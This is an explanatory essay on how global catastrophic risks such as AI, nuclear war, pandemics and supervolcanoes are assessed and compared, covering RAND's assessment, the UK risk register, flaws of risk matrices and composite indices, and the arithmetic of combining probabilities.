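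*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviews the unclassified research on AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Congress had named all of these except AI, along with "emerging technologies", which the RAND team took to mean AI and synthetic biology. The team covered synthetic biology under pandemics.

The team asked the same questions about each hazard: how it could lead to a global catastrophe, what the consequences would be, what people could do about it, and how good the evidence is. They sorted consequences into deaths, damage to ecosystems, breakdown of economies and governments, and loss of "human capability", which includes bodily health and control over one's surroundings. They looked beyond deaths because an event that killed relatively few people could still be a catastrophe if it destroyed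 the institutions that hold a society together.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Increasing, but highly uncertain |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Increasing |
| Climate change | 2°C of warming likely; over 4°C less than 1% | Good on near-term temperatures, weak on tipping points | Increasing |
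| Pandemics | No single estimate | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for accidents and engineered pathogens | Increasing |
| Supervolcanoes | About once in 15,000 years | Clear geological record, uncertain global effects | Constant |
| Asteroids and comets about 3 km across | About once in 10 million years | Geological record and telescope surveys | Constant or decreasing |

The risk from asteroids may be falling because astronomers are getting better at finding them and NASA has tested a way to deflect one. Nuclear risk is rising with larger stockpiles, new kinds of weapons and growing tension between major powers. The team thought that cheaper biotechnology, more travel and more contact with wild animals were increasing the pandemic hazard, but that better vaccines and detection made it unclear how much the overall risk was rising.

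Willis and colleagues also concluded that global catastrophic risk as a whole had been increasing and would probably keep increasing. They never calculated total risk, but the conclusion is reasonable because the only risk that might be falling is so small that its decline could hardly offset an increase in any of the others.

### RAND's case against comparing probabilities

RAND's first reason for not basing the comparison on probabilities was the lack of evidence. AI is new, the last supereruption was 26,000 years ago, and scientists poorly understand the processes behind extreme climate change. Willis and colleagues thought that even structured expert elicitation would probably fail for the newest risks, because the experts would have so little evidence to draw on.

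They also argued that the hazards arise from such different processes that comparing them mainly by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal". They preferred to trace each hazard from its causes to its consequences, an approach some risk researchers call a storyline. This shows which steps scientists understand and where somebody could intervene. For nuclear war, for example, governments could reduce tensions, shoot down missiles, build shelters or stockpile food. For supervolcanoes, the team found no credible way to prevent an eruption, so preparation has to focus on warning, evacuation and recovery.

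The team used confidence levels to describe how well researchers understand what follows a disaster. It gave medium confidence to their understanding of how societies recover from catastrophes, since history has examples, and low confidence to their understanding of whether a collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction. Low confidence means that this understanding could easily change, not that extinction is unlikely.

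Congress required expert estimates of the cumulative risk over the next 30 years, but Willis and colleagues at RAND gave none. The U.S. Code lets assessors omit an individual threat's estimate if that estimate is not "reasonably feasible and credible", but it makes no such exception for the total. A credible total would have been hard to produce, because the chance of at least one catastrophe cannot be lower than the chance of the most likely one, and published estimates for nuclear war alone cover most of the range from 0 to 100%.

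The assessment could have given probabilities for the natural hazards. A supereruption every 15,000 years implies a chance of about 0.2% over 30 years (30 ÷ 15,000), and an asteroid impact every 10 million years implies about 0.0003%. These figures would at least have shown Congress that supervolcanoes deserve more attention than large asteroids, which already have a NASA office devoted to them. The argument against giving probabilities is much stronger for AI and engineered pathogens.

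The team charted the hazards by how far the harm would spread and how good the evidence is, rather than ranking them. FEMA could begin planning at once for well-understood regional disasters, such as small asteroid impacts and hurricanes made worse by warming. For poorly understood global disasters, such as AI escaping human control, the team recommended plans that would work tolerably well in many scenarios.

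### What the US government has done since

The 2022 Act was supposed to lead from assessment to preparation. FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security must add a strategy for catastrophes to federal emergency plans, test it in an exercise within a year, and report to Congress within another year. The U.S. Code requires them to assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments are largely unable to function, and that the armed forces are too busy to help much. No such strategy, exercise or report appears to be public, though officials may have done some of the work internally.

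In *Executive Order 14239* (2025), President Trump told federal officials to move away from an "all-hazards" approach, which prepares for emergencies of every kind. The order gave them 90 days to publish a resilience strategy and 240 days to develop a National Risk Register that would quantify risks to American infrastructure and guide federal spending.

The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (June 2026) came out a year late and still described the register as a future step. The administration argues that the all-hazards approach has "reached the limit of its utility" and that Washington has become the default insurer for even routine disasters. The administration wants to measure risk using realistic assessments rather than "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". The strategy does not discuss nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids, supervolcanoes or climate change as threats,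 and mentions AI only as a technology to build and use.

There is a good case for making states pay for damage they can predict. But a register that requires numbers and excludes speculation will tend to leave out the threats that RAND found impossible to quantify. All-hazards preparation is most useful for those threats, because a food reserve or backup communications network helps even if nobody foresaw the disaster.

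FEMA's future has also been in doubt. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), President Trump dismissed every member of the council that Congress had set up to advise the agency, and a new council charged with a "full-scale review" approved its final report in May 2026. The next assessment under the Act is not due until December 2033. RAND published its assessment six weeks before biologists warned about mirror life, so under the Act's timetable Congress could wait nine years for an official assessment of that danger.

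### Britain's National Risk Register

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July 2026, is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. It is meant for people who plan for emergencies, including in businesses and charities. It places each risk on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood bands on one axis and impact bands on the other.

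Officials start by writing a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk. This is the worst version they consider plausible after setting aside highly unlikely ones. They then estimate how likely that scenario is, and score its effects on such things as human welfare, the economy, essential services and the environment. Outside experts challenge the results. These are the likelihood bands and the bands for deaths in the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023):

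| Level | Likelihood of the scenario | Deaths in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 |

The likelihood covers five years for accidents and natural hazards but only two for malicious acts such as terrorism, because intentions can change quickly. Two risks in the same band can therefore have quite different yearly chances. A risk of 5% over five years is about 1% a year, while 5% over two years is about 2.5%. A short horizon also makes rare disasters look negligible. A hazard with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year has about a 0.5% chance of occurring within five years, which puts it in the second-lowest band.

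Pandemics stand out in every recent edition of the UK's National Risk Register. In the 2023 scenario, half the population falls ill and up to 840,000 people die. A pandemic and the loss of drinking water are the two most severe risks in the 2026 edition, with potentially catastrophic effects and a high likelihood, according to BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes new scenarios for cyberattacks on water, police and digital systems, and a new section on interference in democracy.

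The 2023 edition had separate scenarios for a reactor accident, a large terrorist attack with unconventional weapons, and a nuclear strike between other countries, but none for an all-out nuclear war involving Britain. It covered effects of climate change, such as heatwaves and floods. The government treated climate change itself and AI as "chronic" risks, which develop slowly and do not fit a five-year scenario, and left them off the matrix.

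The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) is now a separate publication covering 26 chronic risks under seven themes, including technology, the environment and biosecurity. Separating chronic from acute risks suits climate change fairly well. It suits AI poorly, because AI develops gradually but could cause a sudden disaster. Readers who look only at the matrix will also miss the chronic risks.

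### What a risk matrix hides

Many companies and public bodies use risk matrices. The best-known criticism of them is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) by the risk analyst Tony Cox. Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than one in ten. One reason is that hazards of very different sizes can receive the same rating.

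Suppose that one cell of a matrix covers likelihoods of 1% to 5% and death tolls of 1 million to 10 million, and that these two risks fall into it:

- Risk A has a 1.1% chance of killing 1.1 million people, so its expected deaths are 0.011 × 1.1 million, or 12,100.
- Risk B has a 4.9% chance of killing 9 million people, so its expected deaths are 0.049 × 9 million, or 441,000.

Risk B has about 36 times the expected deaths of risk A, but both get the same colour and priority. A matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order. A third risk with a 5.1% chance of killing 1.1 million people would fall into the next higher likelihood band and rank above risk B, although its expected deaths (56,100) are about an eighth of risk B's.

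Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's argument, stresses that errors become more common when severe events are rarer than mild ones. Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in some of these cases, because choosing at random would give better results. This can happen even in a simple grid that measures likelihood and loss from 0 to 1 and divides each into two bands at 0.5. A hazard is rated low if it is below 0.5 on both, and medium if it is above 0.5 on one. A hazard with likelihood 0.4 and loss 0.35 is therefore rated low, with an expected loss of 0.14, while one with likelihood 0.65 and loss 0.1 is rated medium, with an expected loss of only 0.065. If likelihood and loss always add up to 0.75, every hazard rated medium has a smaller expected loss than every hazard rated low.

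More severe global threats are often less likely. Small wars and outbreaks, for example, are much more common than enormous ones. Britain's risk register handles this pattern better than many risk matrices do. Most of its bands for likelihood and for deaths are about five times as high as the band below, so a hazard that is one band more likely and one band less deadly than another has roughly the same expected deaths. Within a cell that has limits on all sides, expected deaths usually vary by no more than a factor of 25.

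This protection fails in the top impact band, which has no upper limit. In the first example, the next band up might be "more than 10 million deaths". A war that killed 11 million people would then fall in the same band as the death of all 8.2 billion, a toll about 745 times as large. In the 2023 British register, the top band for deaths began at just over 1,000, so a disaster that killed 1,500 people scored the same on that measure as a pandemic that killed 840,000.

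The lowest likelihood band has no lower limit either, apart from zero. Over five years, most existential threats would fall into the cell where the two open bands meet. An event with a 0.1% chance of killing 2,000 people would share that cell with one that had the same chance of killing everyone in Britain, about 69 million, although their expected deaths are 2 and 69,000. The matrix is therefore least useful for comparing existential threats.

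Adding more bands at the top of the severity scale would let a risk register separate a thousand deaths from a million, and a million from a billion, with no other changes to the method. It would still be impossible to add risks up, because there is no rule for how many "moderate" risks equal one "catastrophic" risk.

### The defence that registers are for planning

Defenders of risk registers reply that the registers are mainly meant to help people prepare, not to rank risks. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes a "transparent by default" approach that gives local communities, businesses and individuals the information they need to prepare. A hospital manager, for example, needs a scenario that shows how many patients to expect and for how long, and gains little from knowing whether a pandemic has more expected deaths than a cyberattack.

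The missing upper limit hardly matters to emergency planners, because they can plan for thousands of deaths and perhaps hundreds of thousands, but no response plan covers the death of everyone. Leaving out the most extreme scenarios keeps attention on disasters that hospitals and councils can do something about. Different disasters also cause similar problems, such as power cuts and shortages of food or water, so one plan can help with many entries in the register.

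Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant who accepts many of Cox's criticisms, defends risk matrices on similar grounds. He finds that they keep a workshop on track, present complicated information concisely and start discussions that are sometimes more useful than the ratings. But he also lists "focus decision-makers on the highest priority risks" among their benefits, which is a form of ranking. News reports that pick out the highest-scoring entries also rank the risks. A government that publishes a grid running from minor to catastrophic should expect people to read it as an order of priority.

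How useful a risk register is for planning depends on whether officials choose the right scenarios. Britain's 2017 register had one scenario for pandemic influenza and another, with up to 100 deaths, for a new infectious disease. Covid-19, a new infectious disease, killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. In 2024 the Covid-19 inquiry found that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, and recommended assessing a range of scenarios for each risk instead of a single reasonable worst case.

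Besides planning a response, a government can help prevent a nuclear war or the release of an engineered pathogen, even if it could do little afterwards. To decide how much effort to put into prevention, it has to consider the scenarios that response planners can ignore.

### A survey of perceptions

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* is based on a survey in August and September 2025 of more than 1,300 people from business, government, universities and other organisations. The survey covered 33 risks, ranging from weapons of mass destruction to inflation and shortages of skilled workers. To be included, a risk had only to threaten "a significant proportion" of the world's economy, population or natural resources.

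Respondents chose the single risk they thought most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. The World Economic Forum reports that 18% chose "geoeconomic confrontation", which includes the use of trade and finance as weapons, and 14% chose armed conflict between states. Its chart of the answers shows about 1% for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons and hazards, and about 1% for infectious diseases. Fewer than 1% chose harm from "frontier technologies", a category separate from AI.

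These percentages are shares of votes, not probabilities. If every respondent thought a trade war had a 60% chance of causing a crisis and a nuclear war had a 5% chance, all of them would choose the trade war, and nuclear war would receive no votes. The question is useful for learning what preoccupies leaders, but rare disasters will almost always rank near the bottom.

Opinion about a risk can also change independently of the danger. Scoop's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) reprints the Forum's announcement that every environmental risk received a lower severity score for the next two years than in the previous survey. Greenhouse gas emissions stayed about the same in 2025 and the planet continued to warm, so the most likely explanation is that wars and trade disputes had drawn respondents' attention away. The time horizon affected the ranking of these threats more than a year of new evidence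 could have, since over ten years the same respondents put extreme weather, loss of biodiversity and critical change to the Earth's systems in the top three places.

### Separate chapters and no total

*Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025), from the Swedish non-profit Global Challenges Foundation, covers climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making, and asteroids. It does not rank these threats or score them on a common scale. Specialists wrote the chapters separately. For example, Johan Rockström, who directs a climate institute in Potsdam, and Fatima Denton of the United Nations University wrote about the stability of the Earth system. The foundation states that the views are the authors' own.

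This format lets each author use the kind of evidence that suits the subject, so an astronomer can give the odds of an impact without a colleague having to invent comparable odds for military AI. It also avoids the false precision of a shared scale. But it doesn't help readers divide a fixed budget among the risks, and they have to compare five arguments that use different assumptions and time periods.

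The choice of chapters reflects a judgement about priorities. The report has no chapter on natural pandemics, and it covers AI only in military decisions, leaving out loss of control and AI's help with making pathogens. Future Earth's *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth’s Stability, New Report Warns* (2025) notes that the report now appears every two years, so it will not cover an omitted threat for at least that long. The authors agree that the world needs better global governance, which may well be right, but the foundation exists partly to strengthen it.

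## When a combined number means something

Some assessments estimate the total probability of a single outcome, such as human extinction by 2100, from any cause. That probability has a clear meaning even if the estimate is badly wrong. Other assessments combine unlike indicators, such as warhead numbers, carbon dioxide levels and disease outbreaks, into a composite score. The score means nothing until someone chooses scales and weights for the indicators, and equally reasonable choices can reverse the result.

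### The chance of at least one catastrophe

Suppose that several threats could each cause the same outcome in the same period, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ. If the threats are independent, so that one striking makes the others neither more nor less likely, the chance of escaping them all is the product of the separate chances of escape. The total risk is whatever remains:

total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

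The usual shorthand is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where ∏ stands for multiplying all the terms together.

Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* suit this formula because they all concern an existential catastrophe within about a hundred years. His 1 in 10 for AI leaves a 90% chance of escape, and his 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics leaves 96.7%. Multiplying the chances of escape for all nine threats gives 82.2%, so the total risk is 17.8%. Adding the nine probabilities would give 18.9%, which is slightly too high because it counts a future in which two threats strike twice over. Ord's own total was 1 in 6, or 16.7%.

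The formula also shows how much each estimate contributes:

| Change to Ord's figures | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8% |
| Leave out nuclear war and climate change | 17.6% |
| Raise nuclear war tenfold, to 1% | 18.5% |
| Cut engineered pandemics to a tenth, 1 in 300 | 15.2% |
| Cut AI to 0.4% | 9.0% |
| Raise AI to 30% | 36.0% |

Leaving out nuclear war and climate change lowers the total by less than 0.2 percentage points. Replacing Ord's AI figure with 0.4%, roughly the superforecasters' figure for extinction from AI, halves it. This substitution is only an illustration, because extinction is a narrower outcome than the one Ord estimates. But it shows that a total like this depends mostly on its largest part, which here is also the least certain. If Ord's AI figure were three times too high or too low, the total could be anywhere from 12% to 36%. The same error in his nuclear war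 figure would move the total only between 17.7% and 17.9%.

*Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a forum post that praises his book, warns that people could anchor too strongly on his numbers. A single total makes this more likely because "one in six" is easier to remember than nine estimates. It also sounds like an empirical finding, although more than half of it comes from Ord's own judgment of the risk from AI.

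Even removing the AI risk completely would lower the total by 9.1 points rather than 10, because another threat would cause a catastrophe in some of the futures where AI otherwise would have. A safeguard against one threat therefore lowers the total slightly more when the other threats are absent.

Totals are also useful for checking whether a set of forecasts is consistent. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' medians for five kinds of threat combine to a 0.47% chance of extinction by 2100, but their median for extinction from any cause was 1%. For the death of a tenth of humanity, the medians for separate threats combine to 7.8%, and the median for any cause was 9.05%. Medians don't have to add up, and the forecasters may have had other causes in mind. Still, the threats the Institute asked about account for less than half of the extinction risk the superforecasters saw.

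The formula works only if every probability concerns the same outcome and period. Combining the chance that nuclear war kills 10 million people by 2045 with the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 would give a percentage that is not the probability of any specific outcome.

A valid total is most useful for decisions that do not depend on the cause. A government considering a large food reserve wants to know the chance of any disaster in which the food would help, and it doesn't matter much whether a volcano or a war ruins the harvest. It would need the separate figures to divide money between preventing wars and preventing pandemics.

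### How a change of scale can reverse a verdict

Composite scores are common in economics and public policy. A standard guide is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development wrote with European Commission researchers. It concerns indexes that rank countries, but anyone scoring global threats would have to follow the same steps. They would choose indicators, put them on a common scale (normalisation), give each a weight, and combine them. The most common formula is a weighted average,

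score = w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + wₙIₙ

where each I is a normalised indicator and the weights (w) add up to 1.

An analyst can normalise values by replacing them with ranks, measuring how far each lies from the average, placing each between the lowest and highest values on record, or dividing each by a reference value. Most of these methods work best when there are many countries to compare. The OECD, for example, could put the same survey questions to every country for its fiscal advocacy index. An index of global danger covers only one world, so its scale has to come from history or from someone's judgement of the worst case.

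Suppose an index covers two threats, climate change and nuclear war, in each of two years. The figures are round numbers, but they roughly match the change since the mid-2010s.

| Indicator | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming since pre-industrial times | 1.0°C | 1.4°C | +40% |
| Average temperature of the planet | 14.5°C | 14.9°C | +2.8% |
| Nuclear warheads | 15,000 | 12,000 | −20% |

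The index sets each indicator at 100 in year 1 and gives the two threats equal weight. If the analyst measures climate change by warming, the score for year 2 is (140 + 80) ÷ 2 = 110, so the measured danger has increased by 10%. If the analyst uses average temperature, the score is (102.8 + 80) ÷ 2 = 91.4, so the measured danger has fallen by almost 9%. The state of the world is the same in both calculations, and both climate rows could come from the same thermometer readings.

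The verdict changes because percentages depend on where a scale has its zero, and 0°C is just the freezing point of water, whereas a count of zero warheads means there are none. Warming since pre-industrial times is a more sensible measure than temperature in Celsius because its zero means no change from the earlier climate. But a 40% rise in warming still isn't comparable with a 40% rise in warheads. Comparing them requires knowing how much harm each causes, which takes modelling that a simple index leaves out.

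Scoring each indicator on a scale between a lowest and a highest value removes the problem with zero, but the result depends on the chosen limits. With scales from 0 to 5°C of warming and from 0 to 70,000 warheads (about the Cold War peak), the average score rises from 20.7 to 22.6, so the danger appears to have grown. If the warhead scale stops at 20,000, the average falls from 47.5 to 44, and the danger appears to have shrunk.

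### Weights and the price of a warhead

Changing the weights can also reverse the result. In the version of the index that uses warming, danger rises only if climate change has more than a third of the weight. Someone who gave climate change 30%, because nuclear war could kill more people in a day, would report that the world had become safer.

The OECD calls weights "essentially value judgements", whatever method produces them, and says this is true of equal weights too. The weights in a weighted average determine how much improvement in one indicator makes up for a given decline in another. Equal weights in the example mean that scrapping 1,500 warheads exactly makes up for another 0.1°C of warming, a trade few people would defend if it were stated explicitly.

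An index can weight one risk more heavily than another without anyone noticing. If it has six nuclear indicators and two biological ones, and all eight count equally, nuclear weapons get three times the weight of biological threats. This can happen just because there is more data on warheads than on laboratories.

The OECD tried several weighting methods on the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, each time using the same data on eight indicators for 23 countries. South Korea ranked 5th with equal weights and 2nd when experts set the weights by comparing indicators two at a time. Norway ranked anywhere from 5th to 16th. These indicators covered things that statisticians can count, such as patents and telephones. Weights for mirror life and nuclear war would probably vary much more.

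Experts can set the weights by each dividing a budget of points among the indicators, though the OECD warns that this becomes mentally taxing with more than about ten indicators. Experts may also give a threat more points because governments are neglecting it. Their weights would then mix how dangerous a threat is with how urgently it needs attention, and a reader of the final score couldn't separate the two.

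### Gains that hide losses

A weighted average also lets a gain on one threat cancel a loss on another, which the OECD calls compensation. In its example, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and another scores 6 on all four. Both average 6, although their conditions are very different. If the scores measured safety from four global threats, a world with the first set would be well protected against one threat and almost defenceless against the other three.

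The usual remedy is a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root. It gives 2.14 for the uneven country and 6 for the even one. This works for threats only if high scores mean safety. If high scores mean danger, a world with scores of 100 and 1 gets a geometric mean of 10, while one with two scores of 40 gets 40. The method would then rate the first world as much safer, even though one of its threats has the maximum score.

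A total probability also lets a fall in one risk offset a rise in another. If the chance of extinction from AI rises by one percentage point and the chance from engineered pathogens falls by about the same amount, the total barely changes. This is reasonable because both figures measure the chance of the same outcome, so nobody has to invent an exchange rate between them.

Another way to avoid compensation is to use only the order of the scores, for instance by holding a vote among the threats on which year was safest. This can fail to produce an answer:

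| Threat | Safest year | Middle | Most dangerous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 2010 | 2018 | 2026 |
| Climate change | 2018 | 2026 | 2010 |
| Biological threats | 2026 | 2010 | 2018 |

In this invented example, 2010 beats 2018, 2018 beats 2026, and 2026 beats 2010, each on two threats out of three. The OECD links such results to a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. The theorem implies that no rule for combining rankings can satisfy every reasonable requirement, so an analyst has to decide which one to give up.

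### How one threat changes another

Adding up separate scores also ignores any effect the threats have on one another. The OECD cites laboratory work in which several acidifying gases together damaged plants substantially more than the sum of their separate effects. The total-risk formula has a similar weakness because it treats the threats as independent.

Risks can be dependent because they share a cause. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a long period of hostility between great powers. If it happens, nuclear war and a biological attack each have a 50% chance of following, whether or not the other occurs. Otherwise, neither can occur. Each then has a 10% chance overall. If they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 19% and the chance of both would be 1%. With the common cause, the chance of at least one falls to 15%, but the chance of both, from which recovery would be hardest,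 rises to 5%.

If each estimate is right and already allows for the influence of the other threats, the total lies between the largest estimate and the sum of them all, however the threats depend on one another. For Ord's figures, that range is 10% to 18.9%. Disagreement about AI alone can change the total by much more than the width of that range.

A threat can also make another more likely, as when climate stress contributes to war. The chance of war is then an average over futures with and without the stress:

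P(war) = P(stress) × P(war if stress) + P(no stress) × P(war if no stress)

If severe climate stress has a 50% chance of occurring, and the chance of war is 12% with it and 8% without it, the overall chance of war is 10%. Preventing the stress would lower that to 8%, but in a list of threats, all 10 percentage points appear under war and none under climate change.

In 2019 Katharine Mach and colleagues interviewed 11 specialists on climate and conflict, whose best estimates were that climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. They thought poverty and weak government mattered more, and expected the influence of climate to grow as the planet warmed. Their estimates don't cover war between nuclear powers, where a link to climate is much more speculative.

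Ord's figures show how much an assessor can miss by leaving out climate change's effects on other threats. Deleting climate change from the formula lowers the total risk by about 0.08 percentage points, while Ord guesses that removing it along with those effects would lower the total by 0.1 to 1 percentage point.

Risk factors may have no row of their own. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen adopt a distinction between accidents with AI, deliberate misuse, and "structural" risks, in which AI harms people by changing the conditions around it. Even if no system malfunctions and nobody misuses one, an AI arms race could push states to cut corners on safety, make conflict between them more likely and draw money away from work on other dangers.

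Nuclear command is the most worrying case. AI that interprets satellite data might catch false alarms like the one Stanislav Petrov faced in 1983, but it might also produce new ones, or leave officers with less time and confidence to overrule it. If AI made submarines and mobile missiles easier to track, a state could fear losing its weapons in a surprise attack and so be tempted to fire first. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This limit is useful, but it does not cover the information a leader would base that decision on.

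AI could increase the risk from engineered pathogens at several points. The *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* from NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear and biological dangers, warns that people could use AI to develop harmful agents and to weaken defences. AI might help them hide an outbreak from monitoring systems, make a pathogen resistant to treatment, or get past the screening of DNA orders. Weaker defences could also make biological weapons look more useful. These effects multiply, so if AI doubled the number of attempts, the chance that each attempt succeeded, and the chance that a release became a pandemic, the risk would be eight times as high.

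But AI can also help defenders. The World Economic Forum's *At biosecurity's frontier, risks and resilience are on the rise* (2026) reports that AI is cutting the time needed for genetic sequencing and disease surveillance from weeks to hours. It also argues that climate change, AI-enabled biology and travel together shorten the time between a biological threat's appearance and its effects. Nobody has good estimates of how these changes balance out, so it is uncertain whether they raise or lower the overall risk.

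### The same deaths under two headings

Because these risks depend on each other, it can be hard to decide which category a disaster belongs in. Dockrill reports that the Lancet Commission counts AI-made bioweapons under AI. The Doomsday Clock's 2026 statement puts pathogens designed with AI under biology. Both choices are defensible, but adding an AI figure from one assessment to a biology figure from another could easily count the same deaths twice.

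Ord estimates the risk from AI at 10% and the risk from engineered pandemics at 3.3%, a ratio of three to one. Suppose that half of the pandemic risk involves AI. If an assessor counted that half under AI instead, the estimates would be 11.7% and 1.7%, a ratio of seven to one. The total risk would not change, but a foundation that divided its grants between the two areas in proportion to risk would move more than 12% of their combined budget from biosecurity to AI.

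Nuclear command raises the same problem. If AI in warning systems raised the chance of nuclear war over thirty years from 15% to 20%, a nuclear specialist would report 20% and an AI specialist might report the extra 5 percentage points. Adding the two gives 25%, which counts the extra 5 points twice. There is also no natural way to divide those points between AI and nuclear risk. The additional wars would require both AI and nuclear weapons, so either specialist could count all of them.

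Double counting adds limited error to a combined total. With two threats, the error cannot exceed the smaller estimate, which is usually less than the uncertainty in the larger one. Double counting matters much more for rankings and budgets.

A convention from health statistics could help assessors of global threats avoid counting the same deaths twice. A death certificate may list several conditions, but official figures assign each death to one underlying cause, so the categories add up to the number of people who died. For injuries, statisticians can also record both the damage to the body and its cause, such as a fractured skull and a car crash. Assessors could similarly use a grid, with rows for what started the disaster and columns for how people died. An AI-designed pathogen would go in the AI row and the disease column, so specialists in both fields would see it, but it would be counted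 only once.

A grid still wouldn't capture conditions that make many disasters worse. The World Health Summit says obesity and poor mental health make people more vulnerable to other threats. For example, obesity is on the Commission's list as a threat itself, and it also raised the risk of dying from Covid-19.

### Are separate lists looking in the wrong place?

Some researchers think the main danger lies in the connections between threats. They often use the word "polycrisis", which the historian Adam Tooze helped to popularise in 2022. In 2024, Michael Lawrence, Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues defined a global polycrisis as crises in several global systems that are causally entangled in ways that seriously worsen humanity's prospects. They described three ways this can happen: several systems come under the same stress, a crisis in one sets off a crisis in another, or two crises keep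 making each other worse.

Sri Lanka in 2022 is a small example. Covid-19 had cut off its income from tourism, and the government had recently cut taxes and banned chemical fertiliser. Then Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised world prices for food and fuel. The country defaulted on its debts in May, and in July protesters drove out the president. An assessor who had studied the pandemic, the war and the harvest separately might have judged that Sri Lanka could survive each one.

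Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, makes a similar argument about AI. Most writing on the subject describes a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system suddenly destroys or permanently disempowers humanity. Kasirzadeh proposes an "accumulative" alternative, in which many smaller harms weaken institutions until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

In a thought experiment set in 2040, AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, criminals use household devices to attack power grids, private laboratories design pathogens, governments watch everybody, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. People usually treat these as ethical or social problems of AI, separate from existential risk. Kasirzadeh argues that they could spread through the economy, politics and the armed forces and reinforce one another, making a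 modest disturbance fatal.

Suppose a society can survive any combined stress below 10 and faces five stresses of 2.5 each. An assessor who considers each stress separately will conclude that none could cause a collapse, but together they total 12.5. If real societies work like this, an assessment that excludes every danger too small to end civilisation alone could miss the whole risk.

The main reply is that interactions are even harder to estimate than the threats themselves. An assessor needs only five probabilities for five independent threats, but 31 to allow for every combination of the five happening or not happening. For the Lancet Commission's 17 threats, the assessor would need 131,071. Forecasters disagree by a factor of eight about extinction from AI alone, and there is hardly any evidence on how a pandemic would change the chance of nuclear war during a famine.

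Kasirzadeh's paper covers three subsystems because a full map of the connections is infeasible, and it leaves probabilities and the location of critical thresholds to other work. The conclusion in the example above depends entirely on the threshold of 10 and on the assumption that stresses add up. Nobody knows what the threshold is for real societies, or whether stresses add up in them.

History is also somewhat reassuring. Between 1914 and 1945 the world went through two world wars, the 1918 influenza and the Great Depression, some of them closely linked, and its population still grew. Interactions can also reduce a danger, as when the Covid-19 lockdowns cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 5% in 2020. The world is more connected now, which helps shocks spread but also helps aid and vaccines reach people. And a collapse would have to be permanent to count as existential. Kasirzadeh's scenario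 is a better explanation of how societies could become fragile than of why their descendants could never recover.

These replies weaken the claim that interactions are the main danger, but they don't justify assuming independence, which treats the interactions as zero. Assessors can also compromise between 5 numbers and 31. In a network where each threat depends directly on at most one other, five threats need at most nine probabilities, and researchers could start with the links that seem strongest. Forecasters can also estimate the chance of catastrophe from any cause without mapping the interactions. Their estimate will include any allowance they make for combined crises, but others won't be able to check that allowance.

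### Dashboards, ranges and scenario sets

The simplest alternative to a composite score is to publish the indicators separately. The OECD quotes the economist Andrew Sharpe on a long-running dispute over whether to combine them. "Aggregators" think a single summary number captures something real and wins the attention of the media and policymakers. "Non-aggregators" would stop at a good set of indicators because they consider any weighting arbitrary.

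A dashboard of separate indicators would show that warming had risen by 40% while warheads had fallen by 20%, and no choice of scale could hide either change. Each indicator could also keep its own unit and level of uncertainty. But readers would have to weigh the indicators themselves, and may do so carelessly. Someone who sees four green lights and one red may feel fairly safe, even if the red one is for engineered pathogens. The dashboard's designers also weight the risks when they choose which indicators to display.

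The two camps could partly agree on a score published with its parts. The OECD recommends that readers always be able to break an index down into its components, and that its makers test how much the result depends on their choices. The Bulletin could publish each threat's share of the Clock's four-second move in January 2026 without changing the Clock itself. If the board couldn't agree on the shares, that would also be useful to know.

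It is often more honest to give a probability as a range than as a single figure, but readers need to know what kind of range it is. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) examined the fear that a particle collider in New York State might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. The theoretical arguments against this were strong. A group of physicists also reasoned that, if it could happen, natural collisions in space would be destroying stars much more often than astronomers observe. They concluded that the chance of disaster over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million, and that the collider could run safely for 500 million years.

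Kent pointed out that this was an upper bound, not an estimate. The true risk might be anywhere from zero to just below the limit. At the limit, 50 million ten-year runs would have a 63% chance of destroying the Earth (1 − (1 − 0.00000002)^50,000,000), so the remark about 500 million years was wrong. Even one run at the limit would cause 120 deaths on average, given the 6 billion people alive at the time. Kent calculated that to match existing policy on radiation, the risk would have to be no higher than about one in a million billion per year, even if future generations counted for nothing.

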